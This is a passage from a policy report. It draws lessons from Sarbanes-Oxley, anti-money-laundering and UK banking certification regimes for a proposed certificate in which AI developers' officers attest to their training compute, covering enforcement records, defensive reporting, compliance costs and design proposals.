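
The results for banks and for all companies may be compatible. If 40 of 688 companies gained 1% and the rest gained nothing, the average gain would be about 6 basis points, which is too small to detect among ordinary daily price movements.

Chang and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the finding of no reaction. Hundreds of companies certified within a few days of one another, so the estimates are sensitive to other events that week. These large companies also made up much of the stock market, so, as Griffin and Lont point out, subtracting the market's return may subtract part of the effect.

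Griffin and Lont measured the size of price movements and ignored their direction. They found unusually large movements when the SEC's order took effect, when Congress passed the act and when companies filed their first certificates. They criticise the study by Bhattacharya and colleagues for treating companies that filed late as if they were a different kind of company, and for including the days around certification in the baseline for normal volatility. They also say it didn't control for earnings announcements, some of which came out on the same days as the certificates.

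In a letter to the SEC, Griffin attributed the larger price movements to uncertainty, and possibly confusion, about what certification and the rest of the new law would cost. The movements therefore don't necessarily mean that investors trusted the accounts more.

None of these studies can measure whether executives certified honestly. A share price moves when investors change their minds, so a signature that everyone expects has no effect on it, whether the accounts are true or false. If investors believe a lie, the price may rise just as it would for the truth. On 14 August 2002, Richard Scrushy, the chief executive of the Alabama healthcare company HealthSouth, swore that its accounts were accurate, although its staff had been inventing profits for years. An event study would group HealthSouth with the other companies that certified on time.

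### Whether executives became more careful

CNN (2002) reported that the order led a handful of companies, including the consumer lender Household International, to restate past results. But Household had also recently replaced its auditor, Arthur Andersen, and the new auditor had reviewed the same accounts. That review may have prompted the restatement, with the certification requirement affecting only its timing.

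Studies of reporting quality after 2002 found some improvement. *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods* (Cohen, Dey and Lys, 2008) found that companies' use of accounting estimates, such as expected bad debts, to adjust their profits increased until 2002 and then declined. But companies began doing more to adjust profits through real business decisions, such as cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward, and an executive can truthfully certify accounts that reflect such decisions.

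The finance chiefs who sign the certificates think some companies report misleading earnings. Dichev, Graham and colleagues surveyed 169 finance chiefs of listed companies for *Earnings Quality* (2013). On average, the finance chiefs estimated that about 20% of companies in any period manage their earnings to misrepresent performance while staying within accounting rules. These are guesses about other people's companies.

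Cohen, Krishnamoorthy and Wright interviewed 30 audit managers and partners for *Corporate Governance in the Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Era* (2010). The auditors described audit committees as far more active and knowledgeable than before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, although several said management still largely decided which firm got the audit.

It is very hard to credit any of this to the certification requirement. The same act created a public body to inspect auditors, barred auditors from selling many consulting services to the companies they audited, and gave independent directors control over hiring auditors. It also protected whistleblowers and required new reports on internal controls. Arthur Andersen had also collapsed, and prosecutors were charging well-known executives, which could have frightened finance chiefs into caution even without certification.

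Researchers can separate these effects by comparing similar companies when only some of them have to follow a rule. Pozner, Mohliver and Moore compared companies just above and below a threshold for exemption from part of the new legislation. After companies restated their earnings, the two groups differed in how often they replaced their chief executives, but not in how often they replaced their finance chiefs, who are more directly responsible for the accounts. The same method can't isolate the effect of the signature, because section 302 of the act applies to small listed companies as well as large ones.

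A certificate can also be false about the work the signer did before signing. World Services Group, a network of professional firms, describes an SEC case against the chief executive and former finance chief of QSGI, a small company. The SEC alleged that both falsely certified that they had evaluated the company's internal controls, and that management's report falsely said the chief executive had taken part in the evaluation. The dispute was about whether particular people had done a particular job, and clause 7 of the draft AI certificate would record that kind of fact.

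### The experiments on signing first

For several years, psychology seemed to offer a simple way to make certificates work better. Shu, Mazar and colleagues (2012) reported in *Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient* that people were more honest if they signed a form before filling it in. In one laboratory experiment, participants solved puzzles for money and reported their own scores. About 37% of those who signed at the top exaggerated their scores, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom. In a field experiment, customers of a car insurer reported about 10% more miles driven when the signature came first, although higher mileage could raise their premiums.

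The original team and two new colleagues then tried to repeat the result (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020, *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty*). They ran five related experiments with 4,559 participants and a direct replication of the laboratory experiment with 1,235, and found that signing first made no difference. They also noticed that the two groups of insurance customers had reported very different mileages before the experiment began, which random assignment should have prevented.

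In August 2021, the research blog Data Colada showed that somebody had almost certainly fabricated the insurance data. The recorded mileages were spread almost evenly between zero and 50,000 and then stopped abruptly, whereas real drivers cluster around a typical distance. The journal retracted the 2012 paper the following month. In 2023, the same bloggers reported signs of tampering in the laboratory data too. (The researchers whom critics have linked to the two sets of data both deny fabricating anything.)

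There is therefore no good reason to expect that moving the signature to the top of an AI certificate would make signers more honest. The failed replications don't show that certificates are useless, though, because they tested where people sign when small sums are at stake and there is no risk of prison.

### How often the SEC pursues false certificates

The SEC enforces section 302 through its Rule 13a-14. Marc Steinberg, a law professor and former SEC lawyer, and A.B. Steinberg examined its enforcement of the rule in an article summarised in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle*. From 2020 to 2024, the SEC brought fewer than two dozen actions accusing chief executives or finance chiefs of breaking the rule. It brought 1,367 enforcement actions of all kinds in the 2023 and 2024 fiscal years alone.

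The figure looks even smaller next to the number of certificates signed. If two officers at each of 4,000 listed companies certify four reports a year, they sign 160,000 certificates in five years. Comparing the two doesn't give the chance of punishment for a false certificate, because most certificates are presumably true and nobody knows how many are false.

Almost all the cases also alleged fraud, with the false certificate as an extra charge. In more than 20 years, the SEC had apparently brought one action based only on a knowingly false certificate and none based only on a negligent one, although the Steinbergs argue that the rule covers negligence.

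The executives the SEC pursued under the rule also normally worked for very small listed companies. The published version of *Unflexed Muscle* (Steinberg and Steinberg, 2025) describes enforcement as "nearly nonexistent" against executives of companies in the S&P 500, an index of 500 large US companies.

When executives do pay, the sums can be small. *U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission Enforcement Based on Deficient Disclosure* (Steinberg 2025) describes the SEC's 2023 case against Newell Brands, a large consumer-goods company, over misleading sales figures. Its former chief executive, whose annual pay had been about $18 million, paid $110,000, or a little over two days' pay. Steinberg considers it rare that the SEC named him at all. At Kiromic, a small biotechnology company, the former chief executive paid $125,000 and the former finance chief $20,000, according to Posner.

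The wording of section 302 may make cases harder to win. In a shareholder lawsuit in 2023, a federal appeals court treated the certificates as statements of opinion. The shareholders therefore had to adequately allege that the officers either didn't believe what they had certified or hadn't made a meaningful inquiry, but they failed to do so (BCLP, *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls*, 2023).

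Enforcement also changes with the government. In fiscal 2025, the SEC started 52 (93%) of its actions against listed companies and their subsidiaries before its chair left office in January, and only two under the new permanent chair (Cornerstone Research, 2025). But the decline had begun earlier. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity FY 2024* (2025) reports that accounting and auditing cases fell from 83 to 45 in a year, and the number of individuals accused from 59 to 37.

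The SEC brought 348 actions of all kinds in fiscal 2026, fewer than half as many as in 2023, although WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026) reports that the SEC's leaders don't measure success by the number of cases. Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure* counts seven reporting and disclosure cases between January 2025 and the end of fiscal 2026, all of which alleged intentional deception.

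### Section 906 and the HealthSouth trial

The SEC can't send anyone to prison, but the Justice Department can prosecute knowingly false certificates under section 906. In a December 2002 letter, the department said it thought it could also use the general penalties of securities law to prosecute executives who deliberately filed nothing. Biden, then a senator and the main author of section 906, reproduced the letter in *Interpretation of Title IX of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, H.R. 3763*. Clause 4 of the draft AI offence would make such a letter unnecessary.

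The closest thing to a count of convictions is in Plourd (2007), which reports that a federal task force on corporate fraud had convicted 1,236 people in five years, including 214 chief executives and presidents and 53 finance chiefs. Only three of the finance chiefs were convicted of direct violations of Sarbanes-Oxley. The task force's total leaves out some of the best-known cases, such as Enron's and WorldCom's, because other prosecutors handled them.

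The first big test of section 906 against a chief executive was the prosecution of Richard Scrushy of HealthSouth, which had overstated its profits by about $2.7 billion. Weston Smith, a former finance chief, testified that he at first refused to certify the accounts in August 2002 because he feared prosecution under the new rules, but that his colleagues talked him into it. He went to the authorities in March 2003, and the fraud came to light. Fifteen former executives and employees pleaded guilty, including all five people who had served as finance chief under Scrushy. Smith and another of the five, William Owens, admitted certifying false reports, among other crimes.

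Scrushy went to trial in Birmingham, Alabama, in 2005. His lawyers argued that the finance chiefs had run the fraud and hidden it from him. The five testified against him, but the defence attacked them as confessed liars hoping for shorter sentences. Prosecutors also played conversations Owens had secretly recorded, which the defence called ambiguous. The jury acquitted Scrushy on all 36 counts, including false certification. Four years later, a judge in a shareholders' civil case, which required less proof, found that he had known about the fraud and ordered him to pay about $2.9 billion.

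Nobody at the criminal trial seriously disputed that the accounts were false, but the prosecutors failed to prove to the jury that the chief executive knew it.

### Certificates as a bargaining tool

Defenders of certification can argue that the number of charges doesn't capture most of certification's value. A prosecutor can threaten an executive with a section 906 charge and then drop it in exchange for a guilty plea to fraud.

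Some evidence supports this. More than three quarters of the task force's cases ended in plea deals, and Plourd reports that the task force credited Sarbanes-Oxley with helping secure convictions. The SEC has also settled many claims of negligent certification with executives who would otherwise have faced a fraud charge in court. At HealthSouth, the threat of prison made Smith hesitate before signing. If his fear of prosecution also helped persuade him to confess, the certificate did more good by its effect on him than by supporting any charge against Scrushy.

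But the act also lengthened sentences for ordinary fraud and created a new securities-fraud offence, which the task force used in more than 50 cases. Either change could have produced the guilty pleas. The task force also had an interest in praising the law it was enforcing. To show that certificates led to the pleas, researchers would need to compare similar fraud cases with and without certificates. Certificates plausibly help in plea bargaining, but the published figures don't show how much.

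### What carries over to AI developers

We can learn little about AI from the share-price studies, because the main readers of a compute certificate would be inspectors rather than investors. Investors learned almost nothing from the companies that failed to certify in 2002, whose troubles were already public. Inspectors could learn much more from an AI developer's refusal to certify, since there is no public record of its training runs.

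The SEC receives tens of thousands of certificates a year and can examine only a few closely. If six developers each filed five group certificates a year, inspectors would have only 30 to check. Many of the certified facts would also be physical, such as the number of chips in a building. A court is less likely to treat "there are 512 chips at this site" as an opinion than it is to treat a statement that accounts "fairly present" a company's finances as one.

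Physical facts would make it easier to prove that a certificate was false, but not that the officer knew it was false, which prosecutors failed to prove against Scrushy. Schedule D and the records of which logs the officer had opened could help prove knowledge. So could testimony from the second signer, though if she had taken part in the lie, she might have the same credibility problem as HealthSouth's finance chiefs.

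HealthSouth's staff also kept many false entries below $5,000 because they knew the auditors examined only larger ones. A developer could similarly keep training runs just under the approval threshold. Inspectors should therefore check some small runs at random and not tell the company how they choose them.

Just as companies shifted from accounting tricks to real business decisions, AI developers whose officers become afraid to misreport compute may put more effort into getting better models from the same number of FLOP, and their certificates would still be true.

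The most worrying result for an AI agreement is that executives of very large companies have almost never faced cases. The leading AI developers are closer in size and political importance to the S&P 500 companies that the SEC rarely pursues than to the small companies it does pursue. Having only 30 certificates to check would make the workload manageable, but it would not make prosecutors less reluctant to charge these executives.

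An AI regulator could avoid leaving the same gap in the evidence by inspecting a random sample of declarations before officers have to certify them, and another sample using the same methods a year later. It could also require certificates at a randomly chosen half of the declared sites first. With so few companies, the results would be rough, and officers might become more careful at every site at once. But the inspections would measure errors in the declarations directly, which no study of share prices could do for company accounts.

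## What anti-money-laundering certification shows

An AI executive who certifies that nobody at the company has trained a model in secret is in a position more like that of a bank's anti-money-laundering officer than that of a finance chief who certifies accounts. The finance chief mostly vouches for her own department's work, while the anti-money-laundering officer has to find out what customers, and sometimes colleagues, are hiding.

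A US bank's board must appoint a qualified officer to ensure compliance with the Bank Secrecy Act, the main anti-money-laundering law, according to Mondaq's *NYS Department of Financial Services Outlines Requirements for Transaction Monitoring and Filtering*. The officer's department checks customers' identities and runs software that flags unusual payments, such as repeated cash deposits just under a reporting limit. Analysts investigate the alerts, and if they suspect a crime, the bank sends a suspicious activity report to the US Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN).

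### New York's Part 504

In December 2015, New York's bank regulator, the Department of Financial Services, proposed that a bank's chief compliance officer certify the bank's monitoring every year. According to White & Case's *Testing the Limits of Bank Officer Accountability*, the department's investigations had found weak systems, which it blamed partly on poor "accountability at senior levels". Regulation Tomorrow's *Potential criminal liability for chief compliance officers included in proposed NY AML* (2015) adds that the department wanted the certificate to make banks' compliance "proactive".

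Under the proposed regulation, known as Part 504, an officer who filed an "incorrect or false" certificate could face criminal penalties. "Incorrect" seemed to include honest mistakes. JD Supra's *NYDFS AML Proposal Would Require* pointed out that compliance officers at all but the smallest companies rely on what subordinates tell them, and argued that only intentionally false filings should be crimes. The Association of Corporate Counsel, which represents companies' in-house lawyers, also objected to the criminal liability.

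The New York Department of Financial Services rewrote the rule in June 2016. The table compares the two versions, using the marked-up text of the department's *Banking Division Transaction Monitoring and Filtering Program Requirements and Certifications*.

| | 2015 proposal | 2016 final rule |
|---|---|---|
| Signer | Chief compliance officer or equivalent | Every director, or one or more senior officers |
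| Work before signing | Review the monitoring programme, or have someone review it | Review the necessary documents and take "all steps necessary" to confirm compliance |
| Conclusion | The programme meets all the requirements, to the best of the signer's knowledge | The programme meets the requirements, to the best of the signer's knowledge |
| Known weaknesses | No changes to the programme to reduce reports or cope with a shortage of staff | Document each weakness and the plan to fix it |
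| Supporting records | No specific rule | Keep them for five years |
| Penalties | Possible criminal penalties for an "incorrect or false" certificate | The department's existing powers, with no mention of crime |

The final rule is more demanding in one respect, because an officer who signs without checking anything has made a false statement about her own work, even if the monitoring programme is sound. But people can disagree about which steps were "necessary", so the draft AI certificate lists dated checks instead.

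New York's Department of Financial Services removed the threat of prosecution from its final rule, but lying to the department could still be a crime. Both the proposed and final rules cite section 672 of the state's Banking Law, which punishes false entries and reports made with intent to deceive. Schulte Roth & Zabel's *NYDFS Proposes New AML Sanctions Programs* (2015) identified that section as the felony provision behind the proposal. The department therefore gave up little that it could fairly have used, since few people would want to imprison an officer for an honest mistake.

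### Enforcement of the New York certificate

The first certificates under Part 504 were due to the New York State Department of Financial Services in April 2018. The Industrial Bank of Korea certified that month that it complied, although the department had found that it didn't, according to Levine's *NYDFS Issues Enforcement Action Against Industrial Bank of Korea*. The department fined the bank $35 million in 2020 and described the certificate in its order, but didn't charge a violation of Part 504.

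New York's Department of Financial Services apparently first charged a company over an improper certificate in August 2022. The trading company Robinhood Crypto paid $30 million for this and other failings. Paul, Weiss' *NY DFS Announces First Crypto Enforcement Action Against Robinhood Crypto for AML* explains that the department called the company's certificate for 2019 "improper". The head of anti-money-laundering at a sister company had acknowledged that Robinhood Crypto didn't comply.

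In September 2023, the department charged another bank with "incorrectly certifying compliance", according to Orrick's *NYDFS settles with bank for compliance failures* (2023). Jenner & Block's *Fintech Focus* reports that the bank, Shinhan Bank America, had certified compliance while gaps it had promised to fix were still open. Shinhan paid $25 million to three regulators, including $10 million to New York. In August 2025, the department fined the cryptocurrency company Paxos $26.5 million, citing the monitoring requirements but not the certificate, according to Morrison Foerster's *NYDFS Settles with Stablecoin Issuer for Alleged Compliance Failures*.

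The companies paid all of these penalties. No public case seems to have punished an individual for signing a Part 504 certificate. The false certificates were discovered because examiners had already found bad monitoring. As with company accounts, the certificate has mainly given regulators an additional charge to bring.

### Penalties for individual officers

Regulators have occasionally punished compliance officers for how they did their jobs. In December 2014, FinCEN imposed a $1 million penalty on Thomas Haider, former chief compliance officer of the money-transfer company MoneyGram, and sued to bar him from the financial industry. He settled in May 2017 for $250,000 and a three-year ban on compliance work at money transmitters. Crowell & Moring's *A $250,000 Settlement with FinCEN Puts AML Compliance Officers in the Cross-Hairs* (2017) describes this as apparently FinCEN's largest penalty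 on an individual, and its first attempt to penalise one for mismanaging a compliance programme.

*Acting Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Settlement Of Bank Secrecy Act Suit*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes what Haider admitted. In April 2007, his fraud department gave him data on 49 Canadian outlets that accounted for about 58% of the reported fraud on transfers to Canada over six months. Four outlets run by one man had drawn 150 complaints and cost customers more than $300,000. Haider had final authority to close the outlets, but the sales department objected and he left most of them open. He had also organised the work so that the analysts who filed suspicious activity reports generally didn't see the fraud department's totals.

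Haider had the authority to act and a spreadsheet that identified where to use it, so his case is a poor example of compliance officers taking the blame for decisions they can't control, though people often cite it as one. For AI, the case better supports the conclusion that formal authority to stop a run may be of little use if the people who want the run can wear an officer down.

In 2024, FinCEN fined Gyanendra Asre $100,000 and banned him for five years from institutions covered by the Bank Secrecy Act. He had been the compliance officer of a credit union, a small member-owned bank, and also ran a money-services business that he failed to register. He pleaded guilty to a crime as well. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Man Pleads Guilty to Bank Secrecy Act Charges in $1B Scheme* describes a plan to bring lucrative, high-risk international business to the credit union. Asre was supposed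 to check business that he had an interest in bringing in. A head of research who certifies his own training runs would have a similar conflict of interest.

### The UK's reporting officers

British law gives the equivalent officer a personal duty backed by criminal penalties. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, staff at a bank report suspicions of money laundering to a nominated officer. If a report gives her reasonable grounds to suspect laundering, she must tell the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable. Failing to do so carries up to five years in prison, even if she suspected nothing. She can also go to prison for warning the customer.

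Nominated officers are rarely prosecuted, and regulators more often fine or ban them. In 2016, the UK's Financial Conduct Authority fined Steven Smith, the former reporting officer at Sonali Bank's British subsidiary, £17,900 and barred him from similar posts. Despite warnings from the bank's internal auditors, he had reassured the board that its controls were working.

An AI law could copy the duty to pass on a report. A head of compute who hears from an engineer about an undeclared run would have to inform the national regulator within, say, two working days. A prosecutor would need to prove only that she received a credible report and didn't forward it. That would usually be easier than proving what she knew about 50,000 chips when she signed a quarterly certificate. I would still require proof that she read the report and understood what it alleged, because five years in prison is a harsh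 penalty for misjudging an ambiguous message.

### Defensive reporting

An officer who may be punished for missing a crime but not for reporting an innocent customer has a reason to report almost everything. US financial institutions filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in fiscal 2023. The economist Előd Takáts called excessive reporting "crying wolf" in a 2011 paper. In his model, raising the fine for failing to report eventually makes reports less useful, because banks send so many that investigators can't tell which ones matter.

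The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large US banks, surveyed 19 of them in 2018. Those banks had reviewed about 16 million alerts in a year and filed some 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, law enforcement followed up on 4% of the reports. The rest may still have been useful, because investigators also search old reports when they open a new case. The 4% figure also doesn't measure how many reports the banks filed out of fear, since a bank may file the same report out of ordinary caution.

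The 2015 version of Part 504 could have made the problem worse. WilmerHale's *NYDFS Issues Final Rule Requiring Certification of Compliance with AML Transaction Monitoring* (2016) explains that it would have stopped banks from adjusting systems that produced too many false alarms. But a company with complete freedom to adjust its system can set it to flag too little. Robinhood Crypto produced an exception report only when a customer's transactions reached $250,000 over six months. Its average transaction was about $50, so a customer making transactions of that size would have needed about 5,000 of them to trigger a report. The company filed two suspicious activity reports in the period that examiners reviewed for 2019.

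Defensive reporting in AI would probably produce an enormous Schedule D, the certificate's list of checks and discrepancies. Suppose an officer lists 3,000 mismatches in the job logs, most of them only a few chip-hours each, and puts an unexplained block of 20,000 chip-hours on page 140. She is safe because she disclosed it, but inspectors may not notice it for weeks.

The regulator could prevent this by requiring a standard format. Officers would list each discrepancy above 700 chip-hours, enough to reach about a tenth of the approval threshold, starting with the largest. They would group smaller discrepancies by site, with a total for each. The regulator should set the 700 chip-hour limit itself so that companies can't choose one that suits them, as Robinhood did.

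### Compliance certificates in US corporate settlements

The US Justice Department uses certificates differently. A company that settles a criminal case often promises to improve its compliance programme over several years. In March 2022, Kenneth Polite, the head of the department's Criminal Division, said he had asked his staff to consider requiring the chief executive and the chief compliance officer to certify, at the end of that period, that the programme was reasonably designed and working (*Assistant Attorney General Kenneth A. Polite Jr. Delivers Remarks*).

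Polite, a former chief compliance officer, argued that the certificate would help compliance officers get data and a voice in decisions, because they could raise concerns before signing. Morgan Lewis' *What DOJ's Chief Compliance Officer Certification Means for Compliance Professionals* traces the first use to the settlement with the commodities company Glencore that year. Another official said such certificates would "most likely" be part of every corporate settlement, according to Covington's *DOJ Signals Requirement for CEOs and CCOs to Provide Compliance Program Certifications* (2022).

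TD Bank pleaded guilty in October 2024, and its *Plea Agreement* (2024) with the U.S. Department of Justice includes certification forms. The chief executives and senior anti-money-laundering officers of the US bank and its Canadian parent must certify that the bank has disclosed any evidence or allegations of certain crimes and that its compliance programme is "reasonably and effectively designed" to prevent and detect violations. Each form states that it counts as a material statement under the general false-statement law, and as a record under a law that sets a prison term of up to 20 years for falsifying documents to obstruct federal matters.

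Even so, a lie would be hard to prove, because the signers certify disclosure only to the best of their knowledge and belief, "including belief based on representations from others". The bank's obligations last about five years, so the certificates won't be due until late 2029 at the earliest.

The department still uses these certificates under the Trump administration, but not always with the same signers. In July 2026, the agricultural company Scoular agreed to pay about $10 million over bribes to Mexican officials, according to Davis Polk's *DOJ's most recent FCPA case sheds light on enforcement trends*. Compliance Podcast Network's *The Scoular DPA Part 4* reports that the chief executive must sign two certificates, one with the finance chief and one with the chief legal officer. No compliance officer signs, apparently because the chief legal officer also holds that role. The commentator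 Matt Kelly objected that this arrangement conflicts with the department's demand for an independent compliance function.

Polite's argument depends on who signs. If a company needs its compliance officer's signature to complete a settlement, she can ask for more staff before she signs. She loses that leverage if the company can have its chief lawyer sign instead, so an AI law meant to strengthen the head of compute has to name that post as the signatory.

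### Budgets and access to the board

Compliance officers often know what is wrong but lack the budget to fix it. Levine reports that the New York compliance officer at the Industrial Bank of Korea warned management at least twice that her department was badly short of staff and technology, and explained in writing that regulators might take action. At TD Bank, executives kept compliance spending roughly flat while the business grew.

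The draft AI certificate could deal with this by requiring Schedule D to list every request for monitoring staff or equipment that the company refused, with the date and who refused it. Suppose the head of compute asks for software to track rented chips and the finance chief refuses. If an undeclared run later turns up on rented chips, the schedule shows that the head of compute identified the gap, and the finance chief has to explain the decision. Inspectors could also read the schedule before anything goes wrong.

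When management ignores a compliance officer, the usual remedy is to give the officer direct access to the board. Robinhood Crypto's chief compliance officer reported to its director of product operations, and the New York regulator suggested that reporting to the parent's board, auditors or risk committees would have been better. FinCEN criticised Shinhan for unclear communication between employees and the board.

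The TD Bank case shows why reporting problems inside the company may not be enough. The U.S. Department of Justice says that senior anti-money-laundering officers and members of the audit committee of the bank's US holding company knew about long-term, systemic deficiencies. These were the right people to inform, and they failed to fix the problem. An officer therefore also needs a way to report problems outside the company. TD Bank's court-ordered monitor has one, since the monitor is directed under the plea agreement to consider reporting misconduct by senior management to prosecutors without telling the bank.

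All of this evidence comes from companies that regulators caught. Nobody has compared similar banks whose compliance officers do and don't have direct access to the board, so we don't know how many problems that access has prevented.

There is also little evidence on whether personal liability drives people out of these jobs. In a 2016 survey by the law firm DLA Piper, about four in five compliance officers were at least somewhat concerned about personal liability, but that doesn't show that any resigned over it. Shinhan had trouble keeping an anti-money-laundering officer, but its chronic understaffing could explain the departures just as well.

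### Why AI developers should be easier to check

A bank has to find a few criminal payments among millions of ordinary ones. Robinhood Crypto, which is small by banking standards, handled 106,000 transactions a day, about 39 million a year. The backlog of alerts at Block, which owns Cash App, grew from 18,000 in 2018 to more than 169,000 by 2020, according to BankersOnline. For six years, TD Bank left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, out of its automatic monitoring (U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A.*).

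Part 504 requires a statement that a bank's monitoring programme meets the rules, but nobody has to certify that no customer laundered money. It is reasonable to ask an AI executive to go further and certify that no forbidden run took place, because runs are easier to check than bank transfers. A large AI developer might have 200 approved runs a year, and staff could read the log of every one. A criminal transfer of $9,000 can look exactly like a legal one, whereas a run at the draft agreement's ceiling occupies 1,000 H100s for about a month.

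The difference is smaller for training runs just above the approval threshold. These are cheap and could finish within days, so finding one among a large company's ordinary computing is more like a bank's problem of finding laundered money among legitimate transactions. For runs of that size, inspectors may have to settle for evidence that the company's checks work.

Most money launderers are customers who have no access to the bank's monitoring software, while a secret training run would need help from employees, some of whom may control the logs. TD Bank also had trouble with insiders. Five of its employees took payments to open accounts and helped launder about $39 million. A developer should therefore keep a copy of its job logs where the engineers who run the clusters can't edit them.

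## Side effects on developers and on where training is done

The threat of prison for a false certificate may change what honest developers do. They may spend more on lawyers and auditors, pay more to recruit officers willing to sign, avoid some experiments, write less down, or train elsewhere. Officers may also report every trivial mismatch, much as banks over-report suspicious payments.

Most of the evidence comes from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act and concerns the effects of the whole act or its section 404, not those of the executives' certificates. Section 404 requires managers to report each year on their company's internal controls, and requires all but the smaller listed companies to pay an auditor to check that report. Companies complained about it more than about any other part of the act.

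### Compliance costs

Companies with less than $75 million of shares held by outside investors could delay complying with section 404. Iliev (2010), in *The effect of SOX section 404*, compared companies just above and just below that limit. His main result, as reported in *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, was that complying raised audit fees in 2004 by 86%, or about $528,000 for an average company worth $135 million. Executives at companies on both sides of the limit had to sign certificates, so the certificates can't explain the difference.

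Larger companies paid more, but less in proportion to their size. Section 404 cost the 1,000 largest US companies an average of $5.9 million each in the first year, according to one survey. Later surveys found that costs fell by 15% to 40% in the second year. Costs fell less reliably near the $75 million limit. The gap in audit fees there narrowed in 2009 and 2010 but widened again from 2011, after regulators pressed auditors to test controls more rigorously.

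The section 404 figures are a reasonable guide to what a carefully prepared AI certificate might cost. The certificate wouldn't require an auditor's opinion on the company's controls, but Schedule D calls for dated checks, and an officer who could go to prison would probably pay outsiders to count the chips.

### Risk-taking and research

Executives who fear liability might also invest less. Bargeron, Lehn and Zutter's *Sarbanes-Oxley and Corporate Risk-Taking* compared US companies with British and Canadian ones that had no US listing, using data from 1994 to 2006. After the act, the US companies cut their capital and research spending relative to the others and held more cash, and their share prices became less volatile. The changes were larger at big companies and at those that had spent heavily on research, and leading AI developers fit both descriptions.

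Bargeron and colleagues concede that something else peculiar to US companies could have caused the decline. In *Has Section 404 of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act Discouraged Corporate Investment?*, Albuquerque and Zhu found that companies that had to comply with section 404 cut investment no more than companies exempt under the $75 million limit. Coates and Srinivasan report that Albuquerque and Zhu also traced the general decline in US investment back to 1999 or earlier, at least three years before the act.

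That evidence isn't conclusive, because the companies near the limit were small and Bargeron and colleagues found the largest changes at big ones. Gao and Zhang (2018) used the same limit and found that companies subject to section 404 obtained fewer patents, especially if they faced a high risk of lawsuits. A company could keep its research budget and still patent less if its managers chose safer projects. The act may have made some companies more cautious, but the evidence for a general fall in risk-taking is weak, and none of it isolates the effect of signing.

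### Leaving the stock market

Some companies escaped the Sarbanes-Oxley Act by leaving the US stock market. *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and Firms' Going-Private Decisions* (Engel, Hayes and Wang, 2007) studied companies that went private between 1998 and May 2005 and found that the number per quarter rose after the act passed. Most were small, with a median market value of $23 million. *Going-Private Decisions and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* (Kamar, Karaca-Mandic and Talley) used foreign takeovers as a comparison and also found that small companies left, mainly in the first year.

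Most of these companies were too small to have to comply with section 404, but their executives did have to sign certificates, so fear of signing could have played a part. Coates and Srinivasan offer other explanations, including cheap credit, a boom in private-equity buyouts and a mistaken belief that section 404 would soon apply to everyone. They also cite research that found a similar trend in Britain, where the act didn't apply.

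Foreign companies could avoid the act more easily, by listing their shares in London instead of New York. In *Regulation and Bonding*, Piotroski and Srinivasan (2008) collected 1,503 foreign listings in the United States and Britain between June 1995 and June 2006. They modelled each company's choice of exchange using its size, profits, industry and home country, along with conditions on each exchange, and tested whether that choice changed after the act.

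After the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, large foreign companies were as likely to list in the United States as before. Among smaller foreign companies choosing between Nasdaq and London's junior market, AIM, the likelihood of a US listing fell by about 28%. AIM was growing quickly in those years, and although Piotroski and Srinivasan controlled for its growth, they warn that it is hard to prove the act caused the shift.

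A company can list in London without moving any employees, so these results probably overstate how readily a developer would move its training. They do suggest that small companies are more likely to leave than large ones.

### Recruitment in UK banking

The UK's Senior Managers and Certification Regime offers better evidence on whether people refuse jobs that carry personal liability. Since 2016, senior bankers have needed a regulator's approval and a written statement of their responsibilities. The regime relies mainly on fines and bans, so it can't show how people would react to the threat of prison.

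Hickman and Brener (2024), in *Accountability in UK Financial Services*, interviewed senior people in the industry and were surprised to hear that the regime had little effect on recruitment. Some interviewees said it could put candidates off, particularly for non-executive posts, but the interviews did not support reports that candidates demanded "danger money". The interviewees were all insiders, however, so the interviews may have missed people who had turned down such jobs.

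Early fears also seem to have faded as people got used to the rules, according to the PRA's *Evaluation of the Senior Managers and Certification Regime* (2020), which drew on a survey of 140 firms and their senior managers. In the survey, 94% of senior managers said behaviour had improved. That figure deserves some scepticism because the PRA runs the regime with another regulator and supervises the managers it surveyed.

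Delays in approving senior managers were a more concrete problem. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2025) describes a 2023 backlog that left firms unsure when they could fill senior posts. Regulators have since cleared the backlog. An AI law could avoid such delays by requiring developers to register their certifying officers but not to wait for the regulator to approve them.

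### Delayed experiments and missing memos

UK banks became more cautious about taking risks, according to a trade association's survey of 60 senior managers described in Mondaq's *Banks are now less likely to take risks*. Behavox's *FCA Releases SM&CR Banking Stocktake Report* says firms also tightened their approval of new products.

At an AI developer, similar caution could slow research. Suppose a team runs five-day experiments, each of which depends on the previous result. It can finish 73 in a year, but only 52 if a nervous head of compute adds a two-day legal review to each.

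For runs above the approval threshold, however, most of the delay would come from the agreement. If inspectors take 30 days to approve each run, the team can finish only about ten a year, and the legal review would reduce that number by less than one. The certificate would do more to slow experiments just below the threshold. These need no approval, but the officer must be sure they stayed below it. A scheduler that automatically stopped unapproved jobs at 9 × 10^21 FLOP would assure her of that without a review.

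Liability can also discourage people from writing things down. The draft pre-run certificate must state the highest compute estimate in any company document, so engineers might stop recording high estimates. Coates and Srinivasan describe a study of companies that had to correct their accounts, which found that those that had previously reported weak controls were more likely to face lawsuits, regulatory sanctions and the loss of their managers than those that hadn't. This may be because managers who hadn't reported weak controls could more plausibly say they didn't know about them.

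Personal liability can discourage record-keeping, but it can also encourage it, because an honest officer wants a record of what she checked. Some of Hickman and Brener's interviewees had seen clearer records of decisions, while others described managers who felt compelled to "lawyer up". A rule that assumes high compute use where logs are missing would give developers less reason to leave things unrecorded, and an AI law could extend that rule to missing estimates.

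### When a developer would move

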